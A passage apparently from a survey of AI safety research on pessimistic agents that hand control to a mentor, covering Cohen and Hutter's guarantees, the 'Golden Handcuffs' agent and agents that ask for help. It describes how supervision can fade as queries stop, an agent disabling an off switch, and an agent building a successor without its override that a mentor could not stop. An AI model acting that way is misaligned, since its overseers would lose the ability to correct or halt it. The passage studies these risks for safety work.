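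The agent needs the separate rule because its pessimistic policy would hardly ever give it a reason to ask. That policy already has the best worst case of all deterministic policies, so handing over to a mentor who follows any such policy can't improve the worst case. Drawing models at random makes the agent give weight to the chance that the mentor knows a better way, in proportion to how probable that is. Lu and colleagues' algorithm also used one attitude to gather data and another to judge the result, but it explored by itself, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent leaves exploration to the mentor.

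Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor if the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor, and actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The policy can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. But the guarantee sets no limit on how long the agent may take to match the mentor.

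The probability that the agent queries the mentor falls to zero over time. Unlike the refusals above, this decline happens as it becomes less likely that the mentor could do much better than the agent. But the effect is similar for someone who wants to supervise the agent indefinitely. The mentor acts only when the agent hands over to her, and she has no guarantee that it will keep doing so.

### Respecting precedent

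The pessimism is also meant to keep the agent from doing harm in ways its designers didn't foresee. Let E be any event that has never happened before, such as a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter consider a world-model that matches the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Both models predict the same observations before E, so their relative probability doesn't change. If β is high enough, the zero-reward model stays in the agent's set, and causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or, if every option has a worst case of 0, hands over to the mentor.

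The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior probability of the model with the zero rewards, divided by w. For example, if w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. A period in which the mentor chooses every action would raise the probability of the true model and make a lower β sufficient.

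The designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognise it. E only has to be simple enough that some model in the agent's class detects it. Disabling an off switch for the first time could be such an event, if a suitable program could detect it from the agent's history. The guarantee would then protect the switch for a different reason than in the off-switch game. The agent would leave the switch alone because disabling it might end all reward, whether or not the agent expected to learn anything from the person who could press it.

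The guarantee doesn't cover what the mentor does, so the mentor has to be someone who wouldn't cause the catastrophe. It also describes an idealised agent, since the calculations are intractable for any rich class of models. The agent is as reluctant to cause a beneficial event for the first time as a harmful one.

### Later agents that ask for help

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from an agent that has a single prior and maximises expected utility. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has been receiving high rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. If it assigns a probability of at least 2/(L + 1), or 1 per cent when L is 199, to being stuck at −L from now on, its expected value is at most −1.

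Whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until it recovers. A mentor also takes over at random, for a number of steps that grows slowly over time. The probability that a random takeover begins at step t is 1 divided by the cube root of t, so it is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000. These takeovers let the agent learn from its mentors without exploring by itself. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor, which Cohen and Hutter could not do. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than that mentor grows only slightly faster than T to the power 2/3.

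The agent plans as though no mentor would ever take over. Fixed rules decide when it hands over control, and it doesn't evaluate whether doing so is worthwhile, so Neth's objection about agents that don't value learning doesn't apply to its deference. Designers could in principle add a similar override to a maxmin agent.

In other work, agents ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) starts from the premise that learning by trial and error is acceptable only if every error can be repaired, and proposes that high-stakes systems have a designated supervisor, such as a doctor who oversees AI doctors. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen. Its decision to ask does not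 depend on how often it believes the supervisor errs.

Fixed rules for asking also have weaknesses. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can't be computed exactly, and it may never achieve something that only a better-than-human performer could do, because the first such achievement would also be unprecedented. Ruling out a particular kind of event requires doubling L for every extra bit in the event's shortest description, so protection against complicated harms requires extreme caution. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the override, and that a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
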